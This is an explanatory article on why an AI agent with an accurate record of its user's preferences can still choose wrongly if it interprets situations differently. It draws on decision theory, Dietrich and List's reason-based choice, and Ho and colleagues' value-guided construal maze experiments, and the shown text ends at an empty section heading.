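# Preferences and construals in an AI agent's model of its user

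## What an agent can know about its user

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering mail or booking travel. Current agents run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. To act for someone, an agent needs information about that person, including their preferences (what they want more or less) and their construals (a psychology term for how a person interprets situations). For example, knowing that a user prefers quiet evenings is of little use to an agent that cannot tell which invitations the user regards as optional.

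### Agents, memory and user models

A chatbot can help someone word an email, but an agent could in theory read a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply, as the Associated Press explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines such an agent as an autonomous system that combines a language model with external tools and works through a task step by step. The tools may include a web browser, a calendar or a mail account.

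Two large companies launched agents of this sort in September 2026. Meta (2026) says its agent, Muse, can fill out forms, negotiate, and recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. In its Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises that its "dots" agents will learn their users' preferences, ways of thinking and standards of work.

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers therefore add persistent memory, a store of notes about the user that the system writes during or after a conversation and gives the model later. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this developed in ChatGPT. The first version, from April 2024, saved notes during a chat and relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. A year later the company added a background process that draws notes from past chats. The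 2026 version also revises notes as time passes, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. OpenAI judges the result by whether the system carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026 on the company's internal evaluations. None of the three criteria measures whether the system interprets a situation as the user would.

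Memory is one source of a user model, which is whatever an agent stores or infers about the person it acts for. The term is much older than language models. In *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, Kass and Finin (1989) adopted Wahlster and Kobsa's definition of a user model as a source of knowledge in the system that contains explicit assumptions about every aspect of the user that may matter to the system's behaviour. They said it mainly contains the user's goals, plans, preferences, knowledge and beliefs. In one of their examples, a student asks a course advisor whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. If the answer is no, a helpful advisor might add that Smith will teach the course next year, that Professor Jones is teaching it next semester, or that Smith is teaching a different course then. Which of these helps depends on whether the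 student wants the course, the professor or both.

Kass and Finin remarked that preferences had received less attention than goals and plans. The balance is different in ChatGPT's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users who had obtained their own data under European privacy law. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. They had a language model sort the entries by the kind of mental state each one describes, and checked a sample by hand. About half of the entries (52%) had some psychological content. Of these, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals, and only 7% recorded percepts, which describe how the person experiences or perceives something. For example, one percept notes that a user finds that marijuana helps them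 slow down and not rush through tasks.

In these figures, percepts, the category closest to construals, appear in fewer than 4% of all entries. The match is loose, since some entries under "beliefs" may also describe how a person sees things. The data also come from the older saved-memories feature. But Dash and colleagues give a reason for the imbalance that may well persist. The system favours durable details, such as a long-standing taste for quiet restaurants, over passing states, such as how the user interpreted a particular occasion.

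### Preference orderings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference, in the sense common to philosophy and economics, as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it ranks X above Y, unlike a judgment that X is simply good. "Prefers X to Y" is usually written X ≻ Y. A preference ordering is one person's ranking of options or outcomes from more to less preferred.

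Theorists commonly require a preference ordering to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. People often fail to meet both requirements. For example, someone who knows which of five dishes they want has no need to rank the other four, so their ordering may be incomplete.

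A utility function represents the ordering by assigning each option X a number u(X), so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. In the simplest (ordinal) version, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same ranking. Expressing how much more a person wants one option than another requires more information, which economists usually get from choices between gambles.

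The two main kinds of evidence about what someone prefers are stated and revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people report, whether or not they are asked, as in "I'm vegetarian". Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from people's choices. Under the simplest rule, if a person picks X from a set that also contains Y, the observer infers that they consider X at least as good as Y. Agents use both kinds of evidence, but behaviour can be weak evidence of a preference. Dash and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else's party.

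A user may also not have a finished ordering of preferences for the agent to find. *Beyond expert users* (2026) draws on earlier work in social science to argue that people often construct their preferences during an interaction, particularly when they know little about the subject. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may have no view on ankle support until someone explains what it does, so asking a long list of questions at the start is a poor way to learn what that buyer wants. It is more plausible to assume that users have fairly settled preferences in familiar matters, such as how to spend an evening.

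Even settled preferences can be hard to infer from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the fruit basket. She declines and takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. An observer who records only "apple" and "nothing" would conclude that Erna prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The contradiction disappears once the options are described as Erna sees them, because taking the last piece of fruit is impolite and taking one of two is not. An accurate record of her preferences therefore depends on how she interprets the offer.

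### Construal

Construal is a person's interpretation of a situation: what they notice, how they categorise it and how they appraise it. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* illustrates this with the familiar drawing that a viewer can see as either a duck or a rabbit, even though the lines stay the same.

Social situations work in a similar way. Suppose a host begins to clear the plates at ten in the evening. One guest is deep in conversation and does not notice. Another notices, and categorises the clearing as either ordinary tidying or a hint that the evening is over. Finally, that guest appraises how inconvenient, rude or risky it would be to stay another hour. These parts can vary independently, at least to some extent. For example, two guests may both recognise the hint, but only one may think it rude to ignore it.

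Each part has its own research literature. The theory of value-guided construal, for instance, explains what people notice as a trade-off between usefulness for planning and mental effort. Work on situation profiles describes a situation by the psychological characteristics one person sees in it, such as duty or sociality.

In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) apply a related distinction to the design of agents. They separate the scene, which is everything an outside observer could identify, from the context, which is the significance the user gives it. The same living room can be "my home" to one person and "someone else's" to another, and the two will behave differently in it. They have not yet tested this conceptual model, but it describes a practical difficulty for agents, which get the scene from cameras, calendars and mailboxes but have to infer the context.

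### Ana and the retirement dinner

Ana ranks keeping an obligation above a free evening, and a free evening above a casual dinner:

obligation kept ≻ free evening ≻ casual dinner

Ana's agent has an accurate record of this ranking and her permission to answer social invitations without asking her. Her former supervisor writes to invite her to a retirement dinner. Ana would consider this an obligation and go, but the agent classifies it as a casual dinner, finds that she prefers a free evening to a casual dinner, and declines for her.

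The agent has applied the ranking correctly. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three outcomes, Ana compares 3 with 2 and would accept, while the agent compares 1 with 2 and declines. They disagree only about which of the three outcomes the supervisor's dinner is.

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI agent's choice with a preference relation and an "interpretation operator" I, which turns the set of options S that the person has in mind into the set I(S) that the agent works with. The agent then picks the best option in I(S). In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature, and the AI recommends one from a political science journal because it takes "economics literature" more broadly than the user does. In Ana's case, S contains "obligation kept" and "free evening", and I(S) contains "casual dinner"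 and "free evening". Her top-ranked option, "obligation kept", is gone before the agent applies the ranking. Ana sees only that the agent declined, so she cannot tell from this one choice whether it has her preferences wrong or has misread the invitation.

Agents already turn down invitations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that, in a journalist's trial of the product, the agent declined a radio show request that conflicted with the journalist's schedule. A calendar conflict is a comparatively easy reason to refuse, and nothing in the report suggests that the agent got it wrong. Ana's evening is free, so her agent has to judge what sort of event the dinner is. Some products would also let her step in. Meta states that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email.

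### Mood, belief and construal level

A person's construal of an event is different from their mood, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent has to record them separately to know both. If Ana comes home tired and irritable, she may dread the retirement dinner but still regard it as an obligation, as she did before. Moods can also influence construals, as when an irritable person takes a joke for an insult.

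Construal also differs from factual belief in general. If the agent had the wrong date for the dinner, the correct date would fix the mistake. But a colleague of Ana's who worked for the same supervisor, and who knows everything she knows about the date, the restaurant and the guest list, may still regard the dinner as optional. The two can differ without either of them missing a fact, just as one person can see a duck and another a rabbit while agreeing about the lines. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because some beliefs, such as Ana's belief that the supervisor is counting on her, directly affect the construal.

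The term "construal level" refers more narrowly to how abstractly or concretely people think about something. Construal level theory, in social psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them in time, in space or socially. A month before the dinner, Ana may think of it as honouring someone who helped her career. On the day, she may think about which bus to take and whether she has a clean shirt. Her thinking has become more concrete, but she still considers herself obliged to go.

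### Markov decision processes

Much of the research on planning and on inferring what people want models decision problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has four components: states (the situations the decision-maker can be in), actions (what the decision-maker can do), transitions (the probability of each next state after an action), and rewards (numbers for how good or bad each step is). "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the decision-maker got there.

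For example, a man is going home from work. The states are "at the bus stop", "on the bus" and "at home". At the stop he can walk, which is certain to get him home in 30 minutes, or wait five minutes. Each time he waits, the bus comes with probability one half, and the ride then takes 10 minutes. Otherwise he is still at the stop and faces the same choice again. He wants to be home quickly, so the reward for each step is minus the number of minutes it takes.

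A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the value of a state is the total reward he can expect from there on. If V is the value of being at the stop under the policy "keep waiting", then

V = −5 + ½ × (−10) + ½ × V

The terms are the five minutes of waiting, the even chance of the ride home, and the even chance of being back where he was. The solution is V = −20. Walking has a value of −30, so he should wait. If the chance of a bus in each five minutes were only one in five, V would be −35, and he should walk. His rewards are the same in both cases, and only the transitions differ. The method adds rewards and weights them by probabilities, so their sizes matter, not just their ranking.

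Xu and colleagues describe personalised agents similarly. At each step the agent chooses an action a based on the state of its environment s, its own internal state h (which includes retrieved memories) and a representation of the user's preferences p. They write this policy as π(a | s, h, p). The formula has no separate symbol for how the user interprets the situation, so the agent can have that information only if h or p includes it.

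The choice of states matters for the same reason. The model's designer decides which differences between situations the states record. If the states in Ana's case list only the date, the place and the word "dinner", then the retirement dinner and a casual meal at the same restaurant that evening are the same state, and any reward the designer assigns to accepting in that state applies to both.

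## The argument that correct preferences are not enough

Ana's agent ranked the outcomes as she does and still declined an invitation she would have accepted. Her case is an instance of a general argument:

1. People's preferences rank situations under descriptions, such as "a casual dinner".
2. Any concrete situation fits several descriptions.
3. Which description a person uses depends on how they construe the situation.
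4. An agent can therefore have the right ranking, use a different description, and choose wrongly.

### From descriptions to choices

*We'll give you what you want* (Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues, 2023) uses a host's question, "Would you like coffee or tea?", to work out what a service robot should store about people's preferences. Neither drink exists yet, so the guest is choosing between two hypothetical situations, one in which they drink coffee and one in which they drink tea. A preference for tea also covers many such situations, next week as well as today. The paper concludes that a preference order ranks descriptions of situations. These descriptions leave out a lot, so the ranking applies only when the situations are otherwise similar. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, for example, may not prefer coffee while in agony to tea while feeling splendid. Preferences also depend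 on purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

Many descriptions of the retirement dinner can be true at once. It is a restaurant meal, an evening with former colleagues and a chance to thank someone. If nobody dresses up, it may even be a casual dinner.

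Two people with the same ranking may also use different descriptions. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, imagine two dinner guests, Pauline and William, who both rank polite choices above impolite ones and, among equally polite choices, larger fruit above smaller. Taking the last fruit of its kind is impolite. When the basket holds two small apples and one big banana, both guests take an apple. When a small chocolate-covered pear is added, Pauline still takes an apple, but William smells the chocolate, forgets about manners and takes the banana. His ranking hasn't changed and still matches Pauline's, but he no longer sees taking the banana as rude.

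In symbols, let ≻ be Ana's ranking of descriptions and let f be the function that gives her description of each situation. She chooses situation s over situation t when f(s) ≻ f(t). Her agent has the same ranking but a different function, g:

f(accept) = obligation kept, f(decline) = free evening

g(accept) = casual dinner, g(decline) = free evening

Since obligation kept ≻ free evening ≻ casual dinner, Ana accepts and the agent declines.

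A wrong description does not always lead to a wrong choice. If Ana preferred casual dinners to free evenings, the agent would accept the invitation for her but still misunderstand it. The mistake might become apparent only when she had a slight cold, which she would treat as a reason to skip a casual dinner but not an obligation. A run of good decisions is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent sees situations as its user does.

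Dietrich and List build their version of f from two sets. P(x, K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) is the set of properties the person cares about in that context. The person sees x as the overlap, P(x, K) ∩ M(K), and ranks these bundles of properties. An agent can be wrong about either set. It may not know that the banana is the last one, or it may know this but not realise that it matters to Pauline. Ana's agent makes the second mistake if it knows who is hosting the dinner but treats this as irrelevant.

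### The objection from complete descriptions

A critic can reply that the agent never had Ana's preferences, only a summary of them in three labels. Ana cares about the full outcome, including who is retiring, what that person did for her, who would be hurt if she stayed away, and how tired she would be the next day. A ranking of outcomes described in full already accounts for manners, risk and obligation. Each outcome has exactly one complete description, so the agent doesn't have to choose between descriptions. If the agent had the whole ranking, it would know that Ana prefers going to this dinner to staying at home, so on this view a construal error is just a gap in the agent's preference model.

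The philosopher Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, describes one natural version of the idea, in which the outcome of an act includes everything that would be true if the person chose that act. Such an outcome is certain to include whatever matters to that person, however odd their goals.

Complete descriptions can also make puzzling choices consistent, as with Erna, the dinner guest who would not take the last apple. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest always takes the second-largest piece of cake out of politeness.

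The mathematics supports the critic. Given any function f and any ranking ≻, one can define a new ranking ≻* of complete situations by letting s ≻* t exactly when f(s) ≻ f(t). The new ranking produces the same choices without using f, provided that the complete situations include the circumstances of the choice. Dietrich and List acknowledge a similar equivalence in their own model, which one can read as either a fixed ranking of options as the person sees them or a context-dependent ranking of options as an outsider sees them.

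In a separate post, *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz adds that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property count. Suppose someone chooses coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue one. A model in which only the cup's colour counts predicts this choice as well as one in which only the taste counts.

### Size, new cases and repairs

One difficulty with a complete ranking is its size. If outcomes differ in only 20 yes-or-no respects, there are 2²⁰ of them, or just over a million, and ranking them by asking Ana which of two she prefers would typically take more than 19 million questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe would take up an enormous amount of space and give little or no guidance in a new situation.

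But a model does not have to store a ranking as a list. If the 20 respects contribute independently, a utility function can represent the ranking with 20 weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute much of the usefulness of utility functions to this compactness. The ranking's size alone therefore does not refute the critic, but it does mean that a usable model has to describe outcomes by a limited set of features. Someone or something has to select those features, as with the states of a Markov decision process.

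New cases are a more serious problem. Ana's supervisor retires only once, so the agent has to extend her ranking from other occasions to the retirement dinner. Suppose she skipped a pizza evening with the same colleagues at the same restaurant, but went to a cousin's graduation lunch even though she was tired. The retirement dinner resembles the pizza evening in its guests and location, but it resembles the graduation lunch in the obligation she feels. The agent cannot use complete descriptions to decide which resemblance to follow, because a complete description makes every event unique. Dietrich and List observe that a ranking based on past choices predicts new choices only among options it already covers. They propose describing options by their properties, which can recur in new combinations.

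Past choices also fit too many rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This could mean the person likes apples more than oranges, but the evidence fits equally well with a utility function that gives a value of one to exactly this sequence of purchases, which doesn't help predict tomorrow's shopping. An agent that has to answer an email needs a prediction, but Schwarz accepts that his very general version of the theory predicts no behaviour by itself. He thinks this is appropriate for a theory about how goals, beliefs and actions fit together.

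The critic could add a measure of similarity to the preference model. That would work, but a ranking of past cases doesn't include such a measure. Two people could have made the same choices about the pizza evening and the graduation lunch and still disagree about the retirement dinner, because they group events differently. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that standard decision theory presupposes a representation that captures everything relevant to the person, and provides no way to judge whether a given representation is legitimate. In Ana's case, the agent got the representation wrong.

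Errors of ranking and errors of description also need different repairs. An agent that recognised the dinner as an obligation but believed that Ana ranks obligations below free evenings would also decline, and correcting its ranking would fix the problem. But if the developer of Ana's actual agent responded to her complaint by ranking casual dinners above free evenings, the agent would accept the next retirement dinner along with every casual dinner she would rather avoid.

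Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, express this division as an inequality. They study reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. Let c be the true context and ĉ the context that the model infers. Let Δ be how much more the person values one option than another, and let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of this difference. Then

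|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the error the model would make even if it knew the context, and the second is the effect of inferring the wrong context. With the utilities 3, 2 and 1 from Ana's ranking, accepting is worth 3 − 2 = 1 more than declining, but her agent estimates the difference as 1 − 2 = −1, so the total error is 2. In the correct context the agent would have estimated 1, so the two terms are 0 and 2. For an agent that recognises the obligation but gives it a utility of only 1, the terms are 2 and 0, so it also declines, with the same total error.

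Pitis and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred answer. Existing models benefited from added context but sometimes failed to fully account for it, and training on these pairs greatly improved their judgments. In other experiments, 16 to 32 expressed preferences were enough to infer a user profile well. But their "context" is broader than a construal because it includes plain facts, such as whether the user is a doctor.

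### What the critic gets right

The boundary between preference error and context error depends partly on the modeller. Pitis and colleagues point out that all of a model's error counts as preference error if the model has no separate contexts, and as context error if a context can be as specific as "the preferred response is this one". The share of an agent's error that is due to construal is therefore undefined until someone has settled which descriptions are available.

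The argument that correct preferences are not enough applies to a ranking of a limited number of descriptions, which is the only kind an agent can realistically store. It doesn't apply to a ranking of complete outcomes that also extends correctly to every new case, because such a ranking already contains the information about construal in another form. A developer could reasonably train a single model to predict Ana's choices without separating her preferences from her construals. If the model predicted well for unfamiliar kinds of events, she would have no grounds for complaint.

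Explaining choices by construal, as the critic does, also carries a risk, because it can make any set of choices consistent. Mamou discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These circular preferences become consistent if staying at home counts as a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering, because then it looks cowardly. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's complaint that, without constraints on how one interprets the outcomes, the theory becomes empty. Inventing a new construal after each of an agent's mistakes would be equally empty.

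Dietrich and List guard against this by allowing the properties a person cares about to differ between two contexts only if the modeller can name some difference between the contexts themselves, such as the presence of chocolate. Another safeguard is to ask people how they see their options. Baccelli and Mongin separate whether a person distinguishes two outcomes as the theorist does from whether the person ranks them as the theorist does. For example, a guest may know which piece of cake politeness requires and still take the largest. Baccelli and Mongin think asking can work in simple cases like this one, but people may not recognise a theorist's description of a more complicated choice.

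### Preferences constructed on the spot

Another objection is that people often construct a preference only when they need it, as a first-time buyer of hiking boots may do. The argument assumes that Ana already had a ranking when the invitation arrived and that an agent could have a correct copy of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews much of the research on how people construct preferences. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they read about survival than when they read about mortality, although the probabilities were identical. The preferences people express also vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People often value an option more after they have chosen it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain.

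Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences as products of people's reasons and values. If we know that someone ranks X above Y but not why, it is hard to tell how they would judge something new. In their three-stage model of decisions, a person evaluates the options by concepts such as helpfulness or honesty, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing produces a ranking, which may be incomplete. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they would risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom may be unable to say which is better.

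Under this model, Ana would first judge the dinner by what loyalty requires and how much she needs the rest, and then form a preference for going. An agent that stores "prefers free evenings to dinners" keeps the result of her earlier evaluations but not the evaluations themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the three stages as a framework for research and report no experiment testing it.

If this is right, the formula with f and ≻ is too simple, because the ranking may not exist until the person has interpreted the options. The conclusion still holds, and if anything the agent depends more on the person's interpretation. But this casts doubt on the idea that each person has one fixed construal for an agent to match. By choosing the wording of a question, the agent helps to produce the preference it is asking about. For example, Ana might answer differently if her agent asked "Dinner with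 the old team on Thursday?" than if it asked "Your former supervisor is retiring and hopes you can come. Will you go?"

Kanwal and Tran consider this a central problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. In their mathematical sketch, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time in response to two separate variables, what the system does and how it presents the options. They propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under some baseline. They leave open how to measure the shift and which baseline to use, so developers cannot yet apply the limit.

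The objection also affects some preferences more than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and describe the values as relatively persistent. Ana may have put obligations above free evenings for most of her adult life, but if two old friends invite her to different concerts on the same night, she may have no preference between the invitations until she thinks about it.

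### When a preference model is enough

Preference models can be tested, which is one advantage that explanations by construal can lose. Some patterns of choice, such as Erna's, fit no fixed ranking of the options as an outsider would list them. Dietrich and List welcome this, because it means the hypothesis of a fixed ranking can be false. Their own model becomes harder to refute as the modeller is allowed to use more properties, and they advise against admitting every logically possible one.

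A preference model is often all an agent needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who otherwise criticise relying on preferences, accept that a single scale of reward can suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework. In these tasks people usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. Kanwal and Tran likewise allow that simpler models may be adequate for systems with limited, short-lived influence. A likely reason is that the user and agent describe the options in much the same way. If both see two cartons of milk as the cheap one and the organic one, f and g agree, and the agent needs only the ranking.

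The difficulty arises when a model learned in one setting is used in another. Reward models typically learn one kind of judgment, such as how well an answer follows instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider them unlikely to generalise beyond that setting. Suppose an agent has learned from a year of holiday bookings that its user takes the cheapest fare, even with a long layover. That is a good model of how the user books holidays. But if the next trip is to a funeral, the agent may see the same airports and fares and book a flight that arrives after the service.

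## What a person notices when planning

Someone booking a flight to a funeral will check the arrival time and probably not the width of the seats. Every plan leaves out most of what is true about a situation, and two people who leave out different things can make different plans for the same goal. The theory of value-guided construal predicts which details people keep, based on a trade-off between usefulness and mental effort. The psychologist Mark Ho and his colleagues proposed it in 2022 in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes it as a normative account, meaning it sets out what an ideal planner with limited mental capacity would do. Experiments can test how closely real people match that ideal.

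Earlier research mostly assumed that people have a complete picture of a task and save effort by imagining fewer sequences of actions. On that view, a chess player keeps the whole board in mind but thinks only a few moves ahead. Ho's team pointed out that the player can also simplify the board by thinking about how a few pieces interact and ignoring the rest.

### Planning in a reduced task

The theory treats a task as a Markov decision process whose transitions come from separate cause-effect relationships. In a living room, one such relationship is that walking towards the couch ends in a collision, and another is that pulling on the coffee table moves it. A construal, c, is a subset of these relationships, and the person plans as if the others did not exist.

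The person predicts what happens next by multiplying the probabilities from the relationships in c. In the mazes Ho's team used, pressing an arrow key normally moves a dot one square with probability 0.99999 and leaves it in place with probability 0.00001. An obstacle in the next square multiplies the larger probability by zero, so staying in place becomes certain once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If the construal leaves out the obstacle, the person expects the dot to pass through it.

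The person then works out the best plan for the reduced task and carries it out in the real one. Someone who represents the coffee table but not the couch may plan to drag the table backwards across the room, and trip. The planning was faultless, given that construal. The theory therefore judges a construal by how its plan turns out in the real task:

VOR(c) = U(plan(c)) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". plan(c) is the best plan in the reduced task, and U(plan(c)) is the total utility the person can expect from following it in the real task. C(c) is the number of relationships in c. Ho's team chose a simple count because they wanted to assume as little as possible about how people compute their plans.

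### Overtaking a car

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off with a driver who wants to overtake a slower car on a highway. Two other cars are in view, one in the passing lane and one parked at the roadside.

Suppose that overtaking at once is worth 10, overtaking after a short wait is worth 9, and a crash is worth −100. Suppose also that pulling out at once has a 20% chance of ending in a crash with the car in the passing lane. Three of the possible construals then compare as follows:

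| What the driver represents | Plan | U | C | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car | Pull out at once | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| Slower car and car in the passing lane | Wait, then pull out | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| All three cars | Wait, then pull out | 9 | 3 | 6 |

A driver who represents only the slower car expects 10, because the reduced task contains nothing to crash into, but on the real road the same plan yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12 on average. Including the car in the passing lane takes one unit of effort and improves the result by 21. Including the parked car takes another unit and doesn't change the plan, so the driver does best to think about only the slower car and the car in the passing lane.

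The theory allows for some randomness in people's construals. The probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(VOR(c)/α), where a larger α means more random choices. With α = 1 and only these three construals available, the driver chooses the two-car construal 73% of the time and the three-car construal 27% of the time, and almost never overlooks the car in the passing lane. The probability that the driver represents an object is the sum of the probabilities of the construals that contain it, which is 27% for the parked car. Ho's team set α at 0.1 for the predictions they registered before the experiments, and at that value the driver would almost never think about the parked car.

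### Same preferences, different behaviour

The driver's utilities are the same in every row of the table. Under the theory's assumptions, a construal can change what a person expects to happen, but not which actions are available or how good each outcome is. A driver who pulls out at once and one who waits both prefer a quick pass to a slower one, and strongly prefer either to a crash.

The careless driver has to notice the other car, and a stronger dislike of crashes would not help with that. If a crash were worth −1,000 instead of −100, someone who represents only the slower car would still pull out, because no crash is possible in that reduced task.

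Banerjee and colleagues show a similar effect with simulated drivers who all have the same rewards. The drivers gain 100 points for reaching their goal and lose 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car that drives onto it slips sideways with probability 0.4. In one scenario, drivers with unlimited attention steer around both patches of ice. Drivers with a moderate bias towards ignoring ice cross one patch, and those with a strong bias cross both and risk hitting the parked cars. The researchers suggest that people may acquire such biases from experience, so that someone who mostly drives in southern California pays less attention to ice than someone from North Dakota. They also run the model in reverse to estimate drivers' biases from how they drive.

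### The maze experiments

Ho's team tested the theory by having people navigate mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal, around black walls that never changed and blue obstacles that differed from maze to maze. They could see the whole maze while planning, so a lack of information couldn't explain why they overlooked an obstacle. The model subtracted 1 from the total utility for each step and each represented obstacle, so representing an obstacle was worthwhile only if it saved about a step or more. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, and the researchers evaluated all of them by computer.

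In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece, 84 in all. After each maze, they answered "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" for every obstacle, on an eight-point scale. The researchers divided the obstacles by whether the theory gave them a better than even chance of being in the construal, and again by whether people's average awareness was above the middle of the scale. The two divisions agreed far more often than expected by chance. The theory also predicted the ratings of another 162 people, who had to plan ahead because the obstacles vanished after the first step.

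Obstacles that matter for a plan often lie close to the route, so people in these experiments might have just noticed whatever they passed. The team therefore designed four "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one. For example, an obstacle might block the way around the other side of the maze, so people have to consider it when planning but never go near it. The team also gave 78 participants a memory test in place of the awareness ratings. Participants saw two positions, chose the one that had held an obstacle, and rated their confidence. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

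Control groups tested whether looking at a maze or moving through it could explain these memories. Eighty-eight people looked at the same patterns while watching for a red dot, each for as long as an earlier participant had spent planning. Another 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without having to plan. Adding value-guided construal to the control groups' answers still improved predictions of the planners' answers. In another version of the task, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. The theory predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them.

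Finally, the team compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors. Some came from algorithms that represent the complete maze and search for promising routes. Others were based on the places a person was likely to visit or on simple distances, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal. The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. Removing value-guided construal always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

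Value-guided construal was the second-best predictor of awareness ratings in the original mazes, after an obstacle's distance from the route. In the first experiment, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit by 499 points and removing distance worsened it by 1,080, on a measure that penalises extra predictors. In the critical mazes, which separate relevance from distance, the fit for recall accuracy worsened by 112 points without value-guided construal and by 6 without distance. People seem to notice what lies along their way whether or not it matters, but they also notice distant things that matter to the plan.

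### What the theory leaves out

Value-guided construal covers which effects a person represents, but not how they categorise a social situation or how rude they would find an action, so it only partly fits Ana's retirement dinner. "Declining will disappoint my supervisor" is a cause-effect relationship, and someone who overlooked it would plan as if declining had no such effect. But Ana's agent could represent that effect and still classify the dinner as casual. Whether the dinner is an obligation is part of the state, and how bad it would be to miss it is part of the utilities. The theory holds both fixed. The maze experiments don't help here, because a route through a maze has no social meaning.

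The theory also gives an agent no reason to plan with its user's construal. C measures human effort, and a computer can keep track of a parked car with very little computation. An agent that copied its user's habit of ignoring ice would be dangerous. An agent might still need to know about the habit, for example to decide when a warning is worth interrupting the user.

### Getting stuck in a construal

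People often keep a construal after it has stopped being useful. Psychologists call one form of this "functional fixedness", as when someone who needs a small shelf sees a box of tacks only as a container. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, explain it by also counting, in the theory, the effort of switching from one representation to another. In two online studies, with 377 and 294 participants, people solved mazes that they could think of as made of blocks only or of blocks with notches. The researchers conclude that the choice of simple, rigid representations explains why people can be flexible in some respects and inflexible in others. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they attribute such errors to a reasonable wish to simplify and the ease of sticking with one's first simplification.

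When switching construals takes effort, the best choice depends on which construal a person already has. Suppose a new construal would improve a plan by 1, but switching to it takes effort worth 2. Someone who already has the old construal should keep it, while a newcomer for whom both are equally easy should choose the new one. Both can be acting sensibly with the same preferences in the same maze, so an agent that knew only the maze and the preferences could not tell which person it was dealing with.

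### Attention and individual differences

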